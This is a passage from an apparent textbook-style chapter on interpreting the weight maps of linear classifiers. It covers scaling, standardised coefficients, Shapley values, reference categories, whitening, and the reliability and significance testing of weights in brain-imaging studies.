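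When we retrain least squares, discriminant analysis or logistic regression on the new features, the weights follow this rule exactly, as long as there is no penalty and the data determine a unique set of weights. With a penalty, rescaling changes the model itself, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights, which depends on the units. For example, if a length has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and is uncorrelated with the other features, ridge with a penalty of λ keeps a share v/(v + λ) of its least-squares effect, where v is its variance. With λ = 1, the share is 100/101, or 99%, in centimetres but only 0.01/1.01, or 1%, in metres.

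### A nearly constant pixel

Standardising removes this dependence on units, and scikit-learn's documentation recommends scaling so that the ridge penalty applies about equally to every feature. But penalising features equally can be a mistake when some of them barely vary.

Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the class label has a standard deviation of 1. A pixel at the centre has a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the label. A pixel at the edge contains only faint camera noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01. By chance, it has a correlation of 0.05 with the label, which would be unremarkable in a sample of 400 images. The pixels are uncorrelated with each other.

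| Training | Weights per unit of brightness (centre, edge) | Weights per standard deviation (centre, edge) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.25, 5.0 | 0.50, 0.05 |
| Ridge on raw pixels, λ = 0.1 | 0.77, 0.005 | 0.31, 0.00005 |
| Ridge on standardised pixels, λ = 0.1 | 1.14, 4.5 | 0.45, 0.045 |

The edge pixel can be four times as bright as the centre pixel on the map, a tenth as bright, or invisible. Ridge on the raw pixels nearly removes the edge pixel from the map, because it varies so little that it would need a large weight to affect the classifier's output, and ridge penalises large weights. Standardising first multiplies the pixel's noise by 100 and keeps the penalty from suppressing its weight.

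The difference matters when new images are unlike the training images. If a speck of dust brightens the edge pixel by 0.1, the last classifier's score rises by 0.45, as much as it would for a typical change in the centre pixel. The problem is even worse for a pixel that is dark in 999 training images and lit in one, because its standardised value in that image is about 32. Pixels already share a unit, which is often a good reason to leave them as they are.

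Something similar may have happened in Qiu and colleagues' second analysis, which predicted how patients' cognition changed over 12 weeks of HIV treatment. The largest weight per standard deviation, 4.3, was more than twice the next largest and was for the free-water fraction in one white-matter tract. This fraction had a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.005. It cannot be negative, so most people must have had values near zero and a few must have had much higher ones. The model used only 27 patients, so one or two of them could account for the weight.

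### The dispute over standardised coefficients

Multiplying a weight by its feature's standard deviation gives a standardised coefficient, which measures how much the score changes for a typical change in the feature. In the wage data, union membership has the largest raw coefficient, at −0.117 for non-members, while the coefficient for each year of experience is 0.035. But experience has a standard deviation of about 12.4 years, so its standardised coefficient is about 0.43, compared with −0.05 for non-membership. The scikit-learn documentation concludes that the scaled coefficients can be compared safely.

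That is too optimistic for these data, because age is exactly education plus experience plus six years in the five records that the documentation prints. Wherever this holds, we can set the coefficient of age to zero, lower the other two by 0.031 and adjust the constant without changing any prediction. The standardised coefficient of experience then falls from 0.43 to 0.05, slightly below that of education. Standardising therefore cannot settle how the features rank when different sets of coefficients give the same predictions.

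King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, makes the more basic objection that dividing by standard deviations does not create a common unit. In King's imagined model, each apple eaten per week prevents 1.5 visits to the doctor per year and each orange prevents 0.25. Apples are better per piece. But if an apple costs 50 cents and an orange costs five, a dollar prevents three visits when spent on apples and five when spent on oranges. Both comparisons make sense because each uses a common unit. The model also includes people's opinion of doctors on a ten-point scale, which has no common unit with fruit.

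King also shows that a standardised coefficient depends on the spread of the sample. Three cases with feature values of 2, 4 and 4 and outcomes of 5, 5 and 6 give a slope of 0.25 and a standardised slope of 0.50. Adding a fourth case at (20, 9.5), which lies on the fitted line, leaves the slope at 0.25 but raises the standardised slope to 0.98. A reader of the standardised slopes would think the relationship had become much stronger, although it is the same in both samples. King scales both the feature and the outcome by their standard deviations. Studies of classifiers usually scale only the features, and in this example the standardised slope would then rise from 0.29 to 2.10.

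Bring, as summarised by Gelman, also objects that a feature's standard deviation measures how much it varies overall, while its weight describes a change with the other features held fixed. If two features correlate at 0.9, fixing one reduces the other's standard deviation to 0.44 of its original value, so a change of one full standard deviation is 2.3 times the typical change. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) reject the use of standardised numbers as measures of effect in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*. Baguley questions the common claim that standardised numbers are easier to compare, since readers who don't know the standard deviations will find them hard to put in context.

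Gelman accepts that standardising does not solve the problems of causation, correlated features or comparison between datasets, but defends it as a better default than whatever units the data file uses. He divides numeric features by two standard deviations to make them comparable with yes-or-no features. An evenly split yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, so going from no to yes is a change of two standard deviations. In a model of party identification from a 1992 US election survey, the raw coefficients are −0.98 for being Black and 0.49 for parents' party. After rescaling, the coefficient for parents' party is 1.66, which makes it the larger of the two in magnitude.

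Standardised weights are clearly better than raw ones for ranking features with different units within one sample. They are bad for comparing two groups of patients or two scanners, because a feature that varies more in one looks more important there even if its raw weight is the same in both. Printing the standard deviations beside the raw weights, as Qiu and colleagues do, lets readers make either comparison.

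### What counts as zero

To explain an individual decision, people often multiply each weight by the feature's value, as Patil did with words. These products depend on where the scale starts. With a weight of 0.5 per degree, a patient's temperature of 39 °C contributes 19.5 to the score, but the same temperature in kelvins contributes 156. The constant b changes to offset the difference, so the decision stays the same.

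The bars from the first section show this effect. When bright pixels were coded as 1 and dark pixels as 0, the vertical bar's score of 2 came from its bright top and bottom pixels. If we code dark as 1 and bright as 0 instead, every weight changes sign and the same score comes entirely from the dark left and right pixels. A viewer would conclude from the first map that the classifier detected a vertical bar, and from the second that it detected the absence of a horizontal one.

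Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this kind of shift to test explanations of neural networks. They added a constant to the inputs without affecting the model, and many methods then gave misleading attributions. They argue that a reliable method should give the same explanation before and after such a shift.

Measuring each feature from its mean meets this requirement. The contribution is then wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ). If half the bars in a collection are vertical and half are horizontal, each of the four pixels has a mean of 0.5 and contributes 0.5 to the vertical bar's score, whichever way we code brightness.

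This formula is also the Shapley value of a linear model if we treat the features as independent. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Applied to a classifier, the method starts from the average score and reveals the features of a case one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected score when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. In a linear model with independent features, revealing feature i always changes the expected score by wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), whatever came before, so the average is the same number. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which presents the popular SHAP version of these values, credits the result to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. (It lists b as the starting value. That is the average score only if the weighted means of the features add up to zero.)

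Real features are rarely independent, and there are two ways to handle this. The interventional version ignores the correlations and replaces unrevealed features with random draws. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the simple formula still holds in this case. The observational, or conditional, version predicts the unrevealed features from the revealed ones. Its values need a different calculation, which *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) sets out.

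The choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values can change which features receive any credit. Suppose a model's score is x₂, and a third feature, x₃, has a correlation of 0.9 with x₂. Both are standardised and Gaussian, and both equal 1 in this case. The interventional values are 1 for x₂ and 0 for x₃. In the conditional version, revealing x₃ first raises the expected score to 0.9, while revealing it second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.45 for x₃ and 0.55 for x₂. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example and notes that crediting a feature the model does not use can feel unnatural.

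The interventional version is faithful to the model, so it also assigns contributions to suppressors. In the Gaussian example with weights (1, 2) and means of zero, a case with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.6 gets contributions of 0.5 and −1.2, so x₂ appears to decide the case even though it carries no information about the class.

Using the mean as the starting point also has drawbacks. A feature at its average value contributes zero, however large its weight, and the mean of a yes-or-no feature is a value no individual has.

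### Reference categories and several classes

Categories have no natural zero, so only the differences between their coefficients are meaningful. The wage model has one coefficient for each of three recorded racial groups: −0.014 for Hispanic workers, −0.009 for "Other" and +0.023 for white workers. Another common approach leaves out one category as a reference and measures the others against it. The coefficient for "Other" is then −0.032 if the reference is white workers and +0.004 if it is Hispanic workers. All three versions give the same predictions, since the constant makes up the difference, but a reader could conclude that belonging to the "Other" group lowers or raises the predicted wage, depending on the version. The gap between white and Hispanic workers is 0.036 in every version, which means the model predicts wages about 9% higher for white workers with otherwise identical features.

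Classifiers with more than two classes have a similar ambiguity in their weight maps. Softmax, the usual extension of logistic regression, gives each class its own map and score. The probability of a class is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Adding the same number to all of a case's scores changes no probability, so we can add any one picture to all the maps. If a pixel has weights of (2, 0, −1) for three classes, then (3, 1, 0) and (0, −2, −3) give the same probabilities. In the last version, the pixel seems to count against two classes and for none. *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes* (2017), a study of baseball, points out that this undermines comparisons between features even within one class, because an arbitrary amount can be added to either feature's weights.

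Statisticians often fix the weights of one class, the reference class, at zero. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that each remaining weight is then the change in the log odds of its class against the reference class when the feature increases by one unit. *Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2023) also fixes one class's weights at zero. This makes the weights unique, but each map then shows how a class differs from the reference, not what is typical of the class. For handwritten digits with 0 as the reference, the map for 8 would show how to tell an 8 from a 0.

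A penalty also determines which version we get. With ridge, each feature's weights average zero across classes, which gives (1.67, −0.33, −1.33) for the pixel above. With lasso, their median is zero, which gives (2, 0, −1).

Combining a penalty with a reference class is riskier, because the reference then affects the model itself. Suppose a feature only distinguishes the third class from the other two. It needs the weights (0, 0, 1) if the first class is the reference, and (−1, −1, 0) if the third class is. The lasso penalty is twice as large in the second case, so the feature is more likely to be dropped. *High-dimensional Feature Selection Using Hierarchical Bayesian Logistic Regression with Heavy-tailed Priors* (2013) warns that the selected features can vary greatly with the baseline class, and treats all classes symmetrically instead. The safest map to show is the difference between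 the weights of two classes, because any arbitrary picture added to both cancels out and the map shows which features favor one class over the other.

### Logistic weights and unexplained variation

The size of a logistic weight also depends on what the model leaves out. Let x and z be independent coin flips with values of +1 and −1, and let the true score be x + 2z. A logistic regression with both features and plenty of data gives x a weight of 1. If we remove z, the probability of the positive class when x = +1 is the average of the probabilities for scores of 3 and −1:

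(95.3% + 26.9%) / 2 = 61.1%

A score of 0.45 gives this probability, so the weight of x falls from 1 to 0.45, although x and z are unrelated and x affects the outcome as before. In least squares, dropping an uncorrelated feature would not have changed the weight. Logistic regression differs because it scales its scores relative to the variation it can't explain. With more unexplained variation, the probabilities move closer to 50% and the weights shrink.

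A logistic map can therefore be fainter for patients than for healthy people just because something unmeasured varies more among the patients. A weight can also grow when we add features, even without suppression. Changes in probability are easier to compare. Going from x = −1 to x = +1 raises the probability by 22 percentage points on average, with or without z in the model. The relative sizes of the weights within one map are also fairly safe to compare, because unexplained variation tends to shrink them all by a similar factor.

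### Mapping weights back from components

When there are far more features than cases, researchers often compress the features before training. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces them with a smaller number of components, which are weighted sums of the features chosen to preserve as much variance as possible. Let the columns of a matrix V hold the weights that define the components, and let u be the classifier's weights on the components. Then

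u·(Vᵀx) = (Vu)·x

so Vu is an ordinary weight map for the original features. It describes the compressed classifier exactly, but it can only contain shapes that can be built from the retained components.

The discarded components may contain the information that best separates the classes, because PCA does not use the class labels. In the heartbeat table, the first component, about 0.73x₁ + 0.69x₂, is nearly all heartbeat and accounts for 97% of the variance. A researcher who keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance would keep only this one and lose the difference x₁ − x₂, which classifies every case correctly. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, the first component accounts for 95% of the variance. Keeping only that component changes the map from (0.74, −0.26) to (0.24, 0.24). The second map is more stable, but its two weights are equal because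 of the compression, so they are not evidence that both features matter equally.

PCA also depends on units, since the variance of a length is a million times larger in millimetres than in metres. Qiu and colleagues therefore based their components on correlations instead of covariances, which prevented measures with large numerical values from dominating.

The choice of compression method can change a map substantially, even when the models predict about equally well. In *A comparison of feature extraction methods for prediction of neuropsychological scores*, Calesella, Testolin and colleagues (2021) compressed 52,326 connection strengths between brain regions with PCA and three other methods, predicted the test scores of 100 stroke patients, and mapped the weights back to the connections. For spatial memory, the four models explained between 20% and 24% of the variance, and their errors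 did not differ significantly. The maps from PCA and independent component analysis correlated at 0.77, but the map from non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds the data from parts that can only be added, correlated with those two at only 0.20 and 0.17. For language, where prediction was better, the PCA and independent component analysis maps correlated at 0.84, and the non-negative matrix factorisation map correlated with each of them at 0.58.

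Calesella and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the non-negativity constraint, but there may be a second reason. A PCA component is a fixed weighted sum of the features, so the equation above applies. Non-negative factorisation estimates the amounts of each part that best reconstruct a patient's data, and no fixed set of weights produces those amounts. Mapping its coefficients back to the features gives a mixture of the parts, which is closer to a pattern than to a weight map.

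### Smoothing and feature selection

Smoothing replaces each voxel's value with an average that includes its neighbours. Suppose that only the first of two voxels contains the signal, with independent noise of equal variance in both, so that weights and pattern are both (1, 0). Smoothing then gives

x₁′ = 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂

x₂′ = 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂

The pattern becomes (0.75, 0.25), which correctly shows some signal in the second voxel of the smoothed data, although the brain has none there. The weights become (1.5, −0.5), because an unpenalised classifier undoes the smoothing by subtracting the neighbour. The second voxel gets a negative weight even though its smoothed value rises with the signal. Smoothing blurs the pattern and sharpens the weights, so a viewer who compares the two maps could mistake this effect for a real difference in location.

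Feature selection leaves blanks on the map where features failed a test before training, so the classifier could not use them. Testing the two heartbeat electrodes separately would remove the second one, and the classifier could no longer cancel the heartbeat by using it.

The choice of test can also favour one part of the brain. Qiu and colleagues began with 147 features and kept the 39 that differed between people with HIV and healthy controls at a lenient significance level of 0.2. This filter kept 23 of 49 features from structures below the cortex but only 11 of 77 from the cortex. In the model of cognition at the start of the study, seven of the eight features with the largest weights came from below the cortex, which the researchers note fits the known effects of HIV. The filter had already produced part of that result before the model was fitted to any cognitive scores. When the researchers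 predicted the change in cognition without the filter, using one type of measurement in one region at a time, the four best-fitting models all used the cortex.

### Whitening

If correlations between features cause misleading weights, removing those correlations before training might fix the problem. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Infinitely many transformations do this, because rotating whitened features leaves them white. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark and colleagues tested five methods that keep each new feature linked to an original one, so that the weights can still be mapped onto the image.

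*Sphering* multiplies the features by Σ^(−1/2), the matrix that gives Σ⁻¹ when applied twice. Symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation are similar but start from slightly different matrices. *Cholesky whitening* takes the features in order and removes from each one whatever the earlier ones predict. *Partial regression* removes from each feature whatever all the others predict. The results can still be correlated, so it is not strictly whitening.

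Under the transformation rule, sphering changes the discriminant weights from Σ⁻¹d to Σ^(−1/2)d, where d is the difference between the class means. The new weights are halfway between the original weights and the pattern, which is d, so sphering reduces a suppressor's weight without removing it. The table applies the rule to a two-feature case that Clark and colleagues illustrate, in which x₂ is a suppressor, both features have a noise variance of 1 and the noise correlation is 0.8.

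| Features | Weights, with the first feature's set to 1 |
|---|---|
| Original | (1, −0.80) |
| Cholesky, starting with x₁ | (1, −0.69) |
| Sphering | (1, −0.37) |
| Partial regression | (1, 0) |

In Clark and colleagues' analysis, partial regression was the only one of the five methods that removed the suppressor's weight. Cholesky whitening would also have removed it if x₂ had come first, so its result depends on an arbitrary choice of variable order.

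Partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − 0.8x₂, which is already the best possible score. The classifier gives x₂ zero weight because the preprocessing has done the cancelling. If we map the weights back to the original features, they are (1, −0.8) again, so the full procedure still uses x₂.

Clark and colleagues warn that the result does not extend to more features, because each new feature then depends on a mixture of all the others. A third electrode in the heartbeat example shows what goes wrong. Let x₃ = s + e, where e is noise, and let s, d and e be independent with a variance of 1. Partial regression turns the three features into

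(s − e)/2, (d − s + e)/3 and e

The best classifier recovers s by doubling the first feature and adding the third, so its weights are (2, 0, 1). The second feature, in the heartbeat electrode's position, still has a weight of zero, even though it now contains the signal. The electrode in the third position did carry the signal, but partial regression has replaced it with pure noise. This third feature is a new suppressor, which gets a weight because it cancels the noise in the first.

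Clark and colleagues also tried the methods on small artificial images with known informative pixels. They trained a logistic regression and two kinds of neural network and explained the decisions with 16 attribution methods. On average, sphering and its two relatives made the explanations nearly as good as those for images with uncorrelated backgrounds. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less, although the two-feature analysis would suggest that partial regression should help more. The gains varied between attribution methods. Three of the four tasks were nonlinear, so the averages are only indirect evidence about the weight maps of linear classifiers.

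Sphering probably works well on images because it removes the correlations between pixels while keeping each new pixel close to the original. But it can't separate more sources than there are features. Clark and colleagues point out that when there are more sources than features, whitening must mix informative and uninformative sources into the new features, which could make the explanations worse. This is likely the case for brain recordings, where a few dozen electrodes pick up activity from far more sources.

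## Would another sample give the same map?

A weight map also depends on which people happened to be in the training data. Researchers can measure this directly by training the classifier on two groups that share no people and comparing the maps. Most researchers have only one dataset, so they usually split it into random halves and train on each. They repeat this with new splits because the maps from any single split could agree by chance.

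### Measuring the agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the correlation between the two maps across features. Many studies report an intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. If uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights of feature i in the two halves and there are p features, then

ICC = Σ(uᵢ − m)(vᵢ − m) / (p·s²)

where m and s² are the mean and variance of all 2p weights taken together. The ICC drops when one map is stronger overall than the other, while the correlation does not. For example, the maps (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation of 1 but an ICC of only 0.13. The overall strength of a weight map means nothing for classification, so the correlation is usually the better choice. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, standardised each map before comparing them, which makes the two measures identical.

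Suppose each half's map is the sum of a part that any sample would reproduce and noise specific to that half. The correlation between the two maps is then the reproducible share of each map's variance. A correlation of 0.15 means that 85% of the variation in weights across features is noise.

Each split-half map uses only half the data, so the correlation between them slightly understates the reliability of the map that the researchers will publish. If doubling the sample halves the noise variance, a split-half correlation of r becomes 2r/(1 + r) for the full sample. A correlation of 0.15 would rise to 0.26.

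### Why cross-validation folds agree too well

Researchers more commonly judge repeatability from cross-validation, because they have already trained the necessary models. In tenfold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts and train ten times, leaving out a different part each time. Similarities among the ten resulting maps do not necessarily mean that the map is reliable.

In ten-fold cross-validation, each training set contains nine of the ten parts, and any two training sets share eight of them. If we treat the map as an average of one contribution from each case, the noise in two such maps correlates at 8/9, or 0.89, even if the labels are random and there is nothing to find. Leaving out one person at a time makes the problem worse, because with 200 people, two training sets share 198 of their 199 members and the noise correlates at 0.995.

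Tian and Zalesky compared the approaches on the same brain scans, using ridge regression. The ICC was above 0.98 across folds for every cognitive measure, but 0.15 or less between separate halves. The fold-based figure mostly shows that a model changes little when a tenth of its training data changes. This is useful for understanding the training procedure, but gives almost no indication of what a new group of volunteers would produce.

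### Cognition from 200 brains

Tian and Zalesky used scans of healthy adults aged 22 to 37 from the Human Connectome Project, a large public dataset. The features were 70,500 connection strengths between 376 brain regions. They used these to predict fluid intelligence (measured with visual puzzles), crystallised intelligence (measured with a vocabulary test), a composite cognitive score and, for comparison, sex. They drew 400 unrelated people, split them into halves of 200 and repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

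The table gives their average results. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual values for ridge, and the other columns are ICCs between halves.

| Target | Accuracy | Lasso weights | Ridge weights | Ridge patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Composite score | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Crystallised intelligence | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
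| Sex | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

Lasso's weights were the least repeatable, as expected, because lasso picks arbitrarily among near-duplicate features. Kernel ridge did somewhat better than ordinary ridge on the cognitive measures, but the repeatability of its weights was still 0.25 or lower. The training algorithm did not cause this, because refitting a model to the same people with different random settings gave almost identical weights. Nor can the scans fully explain it, since the same connections gave much more repeatable maps when the models predicted sex.

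Adding up the weights within regions did not make the maps consistent between halves. In a typical pair of halves, the converted map for fluid intelligence had high positive values in the temporal cortex for one half and in the prefrontal cortex and striatum for the other. Either half could have been a published study, and readers would have drawn different conclusions from the two about where intelligence lies in the brain.

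Tian and Zalesky also tested each connection separately. The resulting statistics were more repeatable than the raw weights, but their repeatability was still below 0.4 for cognition. Applying a significance threshold largely eliminated it. For a given cognitive measure, only 24 to 36 of the 200 halves had any connection that passed, and the lists from paired halves hardly overlapped. A connection just above the threshold in one half can easily fall below it in the other.

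Doubling the sample to 800 people made the weights only modestly more repeatable, and dividing the brain more coarsely helped more. The ICC of the ridge weights for cognition rose from below 0.1 with 300 brain networks to above 0.3 with 15, but accuracy fell by between 9% and 45%. Tian and Zalesky concluded that there is a trade-off between accuracy and repeatability.

They suggest that people may solve the same puzzles with different mental strategies. Several different maps would then predict intelligence about equally well, and which one the model learns would depend on the sample. This is possible, but weak effects, a few hundred people and tens of thousands of correlated features would produce unstable weights even if everyone used the same strategy.

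### The same test with 2,630 children per half

Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. (This is a different study from the meta-matching study, whose first author is also called Chen.) They used scans of 5,260 unrelated children from a multi-site US study, and predicted 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health from 87,571 connections. They grouped the sites into ten clusters and tried all 126 ways of dividing the clusters into two sets of five, so no site contributed to both halves.

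| Kernel ridge | Accuracy | Weights | Single connections | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Personality | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Mental health | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The patterns were far more repeatable than in the earlier study, but the raw weights were no better. With ordinary ridge regression, the ICC of the weights for cognition was only 0.08. Patterns from a sample of 200 children were more repeatable than raw weights from a sample of 2,630. Chen and colleagues recommend against interpreting regression weights at all.

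Surprisingly, a sample thirteen times as large did not make the raw weights more reliable. If the noise shrank in proportion to the sample, the ICC should have risen from 0.15 with 200 people per half to about 0.7. Part of the reason may be that the children had up to 20 minutes of scanning, while the adults had about an hour. There were also still 33 connections for every child, so the data left most directions of the weight map undetermined.

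The earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9 shows why the conversion helps so much. With 100 cases, the shared part of the two features' weights was 0.24 with a standard error of 0.04, and the opposing part was 0.50 with a standard error of 0.19. Multiplying by the covariance matrix scales the shared part by 1.9 and the opposing part by 0.1. This reduces the standard error of the opposing part to 0.02 and removes most of the disagreement between samples.

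Predictions are insensitive to the same noise. Chen and colleagues show that if the true relationship is linear, the average squared prediction error is

irreducible noise + the average of ΔwᵀΣΔw

where Δw is the error in the weights and Σ the covariance of the features. In the two-feature example, weights that are both too high by 0.5 add 0.95 to the error. Weights that are wrong by 0.5 in opposite directions add only 0.05.

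### How far to trust a repeatable pattern

The personality model predicted almost nothing, but its map was surprisingly repeatable. Its predictions correlated with the children's actual scores at only 0.07, which is about half a percent of the variance, while the patterns had an ICC of 0.57.

Some of the agreement probably comes from the features. Two halves of a large sample have nearly the same covariance matrix, so one large source of variation can dominate both patterns, as the heartbeat did earlier. If a personality trait is even faintly linked to such a source, both patterns will show the whole source. The repeatable part of the map may then be the shape of that source, and reading its details as a map of personality would be a mistake.

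This would also explain why Tian and Zalesky's ICCs for fluid intelligence varied more across splits after the conversion. The conversion raised the average ICC from 0.11 to 0.18, but it also raised the standard deviation across splits from 0.04 to 0.25. If a few large sources dominate every pattern, agreement between two halves is high when those sources have the same signs in both and very low otherwise.

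The same mechanism may be why patterns repeated better than single-connection tests. Haufe and colleagues showed that the two maps would be the same for least squares with no penalty and enough data. Chen and colleagues suggest that covariances with the model's predictions are steadier because the predictions are less noisy than the children's measured scores. That is plausible, but a penalty also spreads the signal to correlated features, and the resulting smoother map can be steadier without being more accurate.

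### Does accuracy go with repeatability?

Chen and colleagues reject a general trade-off between accuracy and repeatability. Across their 36 measures, more accurate kernel ridge models also had more repeatable maps. The correlation between accuracy and repeatability (ICC) was 0.78 for patterns and 0.97 for raw weights. They found no clear relation when comparing training methods. For cognition, ordinary ridge predicted better than kernel ridge (0.25 against 0.16), but its patterns were slightly less repeatable (0.68 against 0.75).

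The two studies contradict each other less than it seems. Chen and colleagues point out that their ICCs were similar to Tian and Zalesky's when they used samples of 400, so sample size accounts for most of the difference in reliability. The studies also varied different things when they examined accuracy. A trait with a stronger link to the brain is easier to predict and easier to map, as Tian and Zalesky's table shows, with sex at the bottom and fluid intelligence at the top. Tian and Zalesky found a trade-off between accuracy and reliability when they held the trait constant and changed the resolution. Coarser regions average out noise and leave fewer near-duplicate features, which makes the weights more stable, but they also discard detail that helps prediction.

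Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, looked for the same relation outside brain imaging. They collected 25 public datasets on subjects such as spam, frog calls, tumours and house prices. For the tasks with a known outcome, they ranked the features using methods including lasso, ridge, linear support vector machines, tree-based models and several techniques for explaining neural networks. They trained each model on 100 random splits of each dataset and compared the top-ranked features.

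One of their measures, average overlap, averages the share of features that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two and so on up to their top k. The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C have shares of 0, 1 and 1, so their average overlap is 0.67. The measure penalises swaps near the top, and near-duplicate features will often produce such swaps.

The rankings were generally unstable, and less stable than the predictions. Linear and tree-based models did comparatively well, but no method was the most stable on every dataset. On one genetic dataset, a method based on random forests had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method, including the linear ones, was below 0.3. Gan and colleagues conclude that simple models are not necessarily stable. Random training sets drawn from one dataset share examples, so completely new data would probably give even lower scores.

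They found no reliable link between accuracy and stability, either across methods on one dataset or across datasets for one method. The result across methods agrees with what Chen and colleagues found. The comparison across datasets does not test Chen and colleagues' main result, because the datasets differ in their features as well as their targets. A dataset of frog calls, for example, can be easy to classify because many features duplicate one another, but this duplication also makes each feature's ranking unstable. So higher accuracy is a reason to expect a more stable map only if the features and the method are the same.

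### Testing weights by shuffling labels

Many researchers want a list of significant voxels, and they usually set the threshold with a permutation test. They shuffle the class labels among the cases, retrain the classifier and record every weight, then repeat this thousands of times. A voxel's p-value is the share of shuffles in which its weight was at least as large as the real one. *Support vector machine-based classification of schizophrenia patients and healthy controls* used 5,000 shuffles.

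The null hypothesis concerns all the voxels at once, which makes it broader than most readers assume. That study describes it as no association between the labels and "the global structure of the training data". *Support vector machine classification of arterial volume‐weighted arterial spin tagging images* describes it as no difference between the two brain states, which would make the labels inconsequential. A significant weight is therefore evidence that something in the brain differs between the classes, but it doesn't follow that the voxel with that weight differs.

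In the earlier Gaussian example, x₂ carries no information about the class but gets twice the weight of x₁. With 50 cases in each class, least squares gives weights of about 0.56 and 1.12. After shuffling, the weights scatter around zero with standard deviations of about 0.06 and 0.29. The weight of x₂, the suppressor, is therefore 3.9 standard deviations from zero, which would happen by chance in about one of 10,000 shuffles. The test is working as designed when it marks this uninformative feature as highly significant.

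Thousands of retrainings take a long time on whole-brain images. Gaonkar and Davatzikos (2013), in *Analytic estimation of statistical significance maps for support vector machine*, show that a formula can approximate the result. *Sign-Consistency Based Variable Importance for Machine Learning in Brain Imaging* sets out the reasoning. When voxels greatly outnumber people, practically every training case ends up as a support vector, meaning that it helps to determine the boundary. The weights are then approximately

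w = By

where y is the list of labels, +1 or −1, and the matrix B depends only on the scans. Shuffling changes y and leaves B alone, so each weight is a sum of fixed numbers with random signs. If the classes are equally common and we treat the labels as independent, the sum has a mean of zero and a variance equal to the sum of the squared numbers.

For example, suppose a voxel's row of B is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.4) and the four labels are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The weight is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0, and its variance under shuffling is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.30, so the weight is 1.8 standard deviations from zero. With realistic numbers of people, the weight's distribution under shuffling is close to a bell curve, which is used to calculate the p-value. A related version tests each weight's contribution to the margin. Both tests use algebra instead of shuffling, with the same null hypothesis.

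*Decoding the perception of pain from fMRI using multivariate pattern analysis* ran 2,000 shuffles and found that fewer than 0.01% of voxels had weights that departed detectably from the bell curve.

### Thousands of tests at once

A brain image might have 100,000 voxels, so a threshold of p = 0.05 would mark about 5,000 of them by chance. The pain study therefore used a family-wise correction, which limits the probability of even one false positive to 5%. *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping* (Stelzer, Buschmann and colleagues, 2014) also combined shuffling with a correction for multiple comparisons. In a simulation and in high-resolution scans, its maps were spatially more precise than searchlight maps, which exaggerated the size of informative areas.

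A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels that pass. If 1,000 of the 100,000 voxels have p-values below 0.0005, chance would account for at most about 50 of them, or 5%. A researcher who can accept 5% false positives can report all 1,000.

Neither correction changes the null hypothesis behind the p-values. If the p-values come from shuffled labels, a "false" positive is one that would arise if the labels were meaningless, so suppressors can pass both corrections.

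### Bootstrapping and conditional tests

Sharma and colleagues used bootstrapping on the physics data. This method keeps the labels attached to their cases and retrains the classifier on random draws in which some cases appear several times and others not at all. The spread of a weight over many draws estimates how much it would vary between real samples. If zero lies far outside that spread, they reject the null hypothesis that the weight would average zero over repeated samples. Because a penalty pulls the weights towards zero, the test applies to the penalised weight, which may differ from the one that unlimited data would give.

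The spread of the bootstrap maps is useful here, but their agreement with one another isn't, because they all scatter around the original map. Two of them would correlate at about 0.5 even if the labels were meaningless. Counting how often lasso or another selection method keeps a feature has a similar weakness, although a low count is still informative. Tian and Zalesky cite work by O'Connor and colleagues in which fewer than 1% of 35,778 connections were kept in more than 90% of the resamples.

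*Decoding with Confidence* (Chevalier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) argues that simply thresholding a decoder's map is not a correct inference procedure, and proposes a framework with statistical guarantees. Chevalier's *Statistical Control of Sparse Models in High Dimension* states the aim as finding the features that are predictive "conditionally to others" while controlling false discoveries. The null hypothesis for each feature is that it adds nothing to a linear prediction once all the other features are known.

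One tool for this is the desparsified lasso. Least squares relies on the part of each feature that the other features don't predict, and no such part remains when features outnumber cases. The desparsified lasso uses a penalty when predicting each feature from the others, which leaves a remainder, and then corrects the bias that the penalty introduces. According to *Statistical control for spatio-temporal MEG/EEG source imaging with desparsified multi-task Lasso* (2020), the distribution of the resulting estimates approaches a bell curve as the sample grows, if few features matter and their correlations are moderate.

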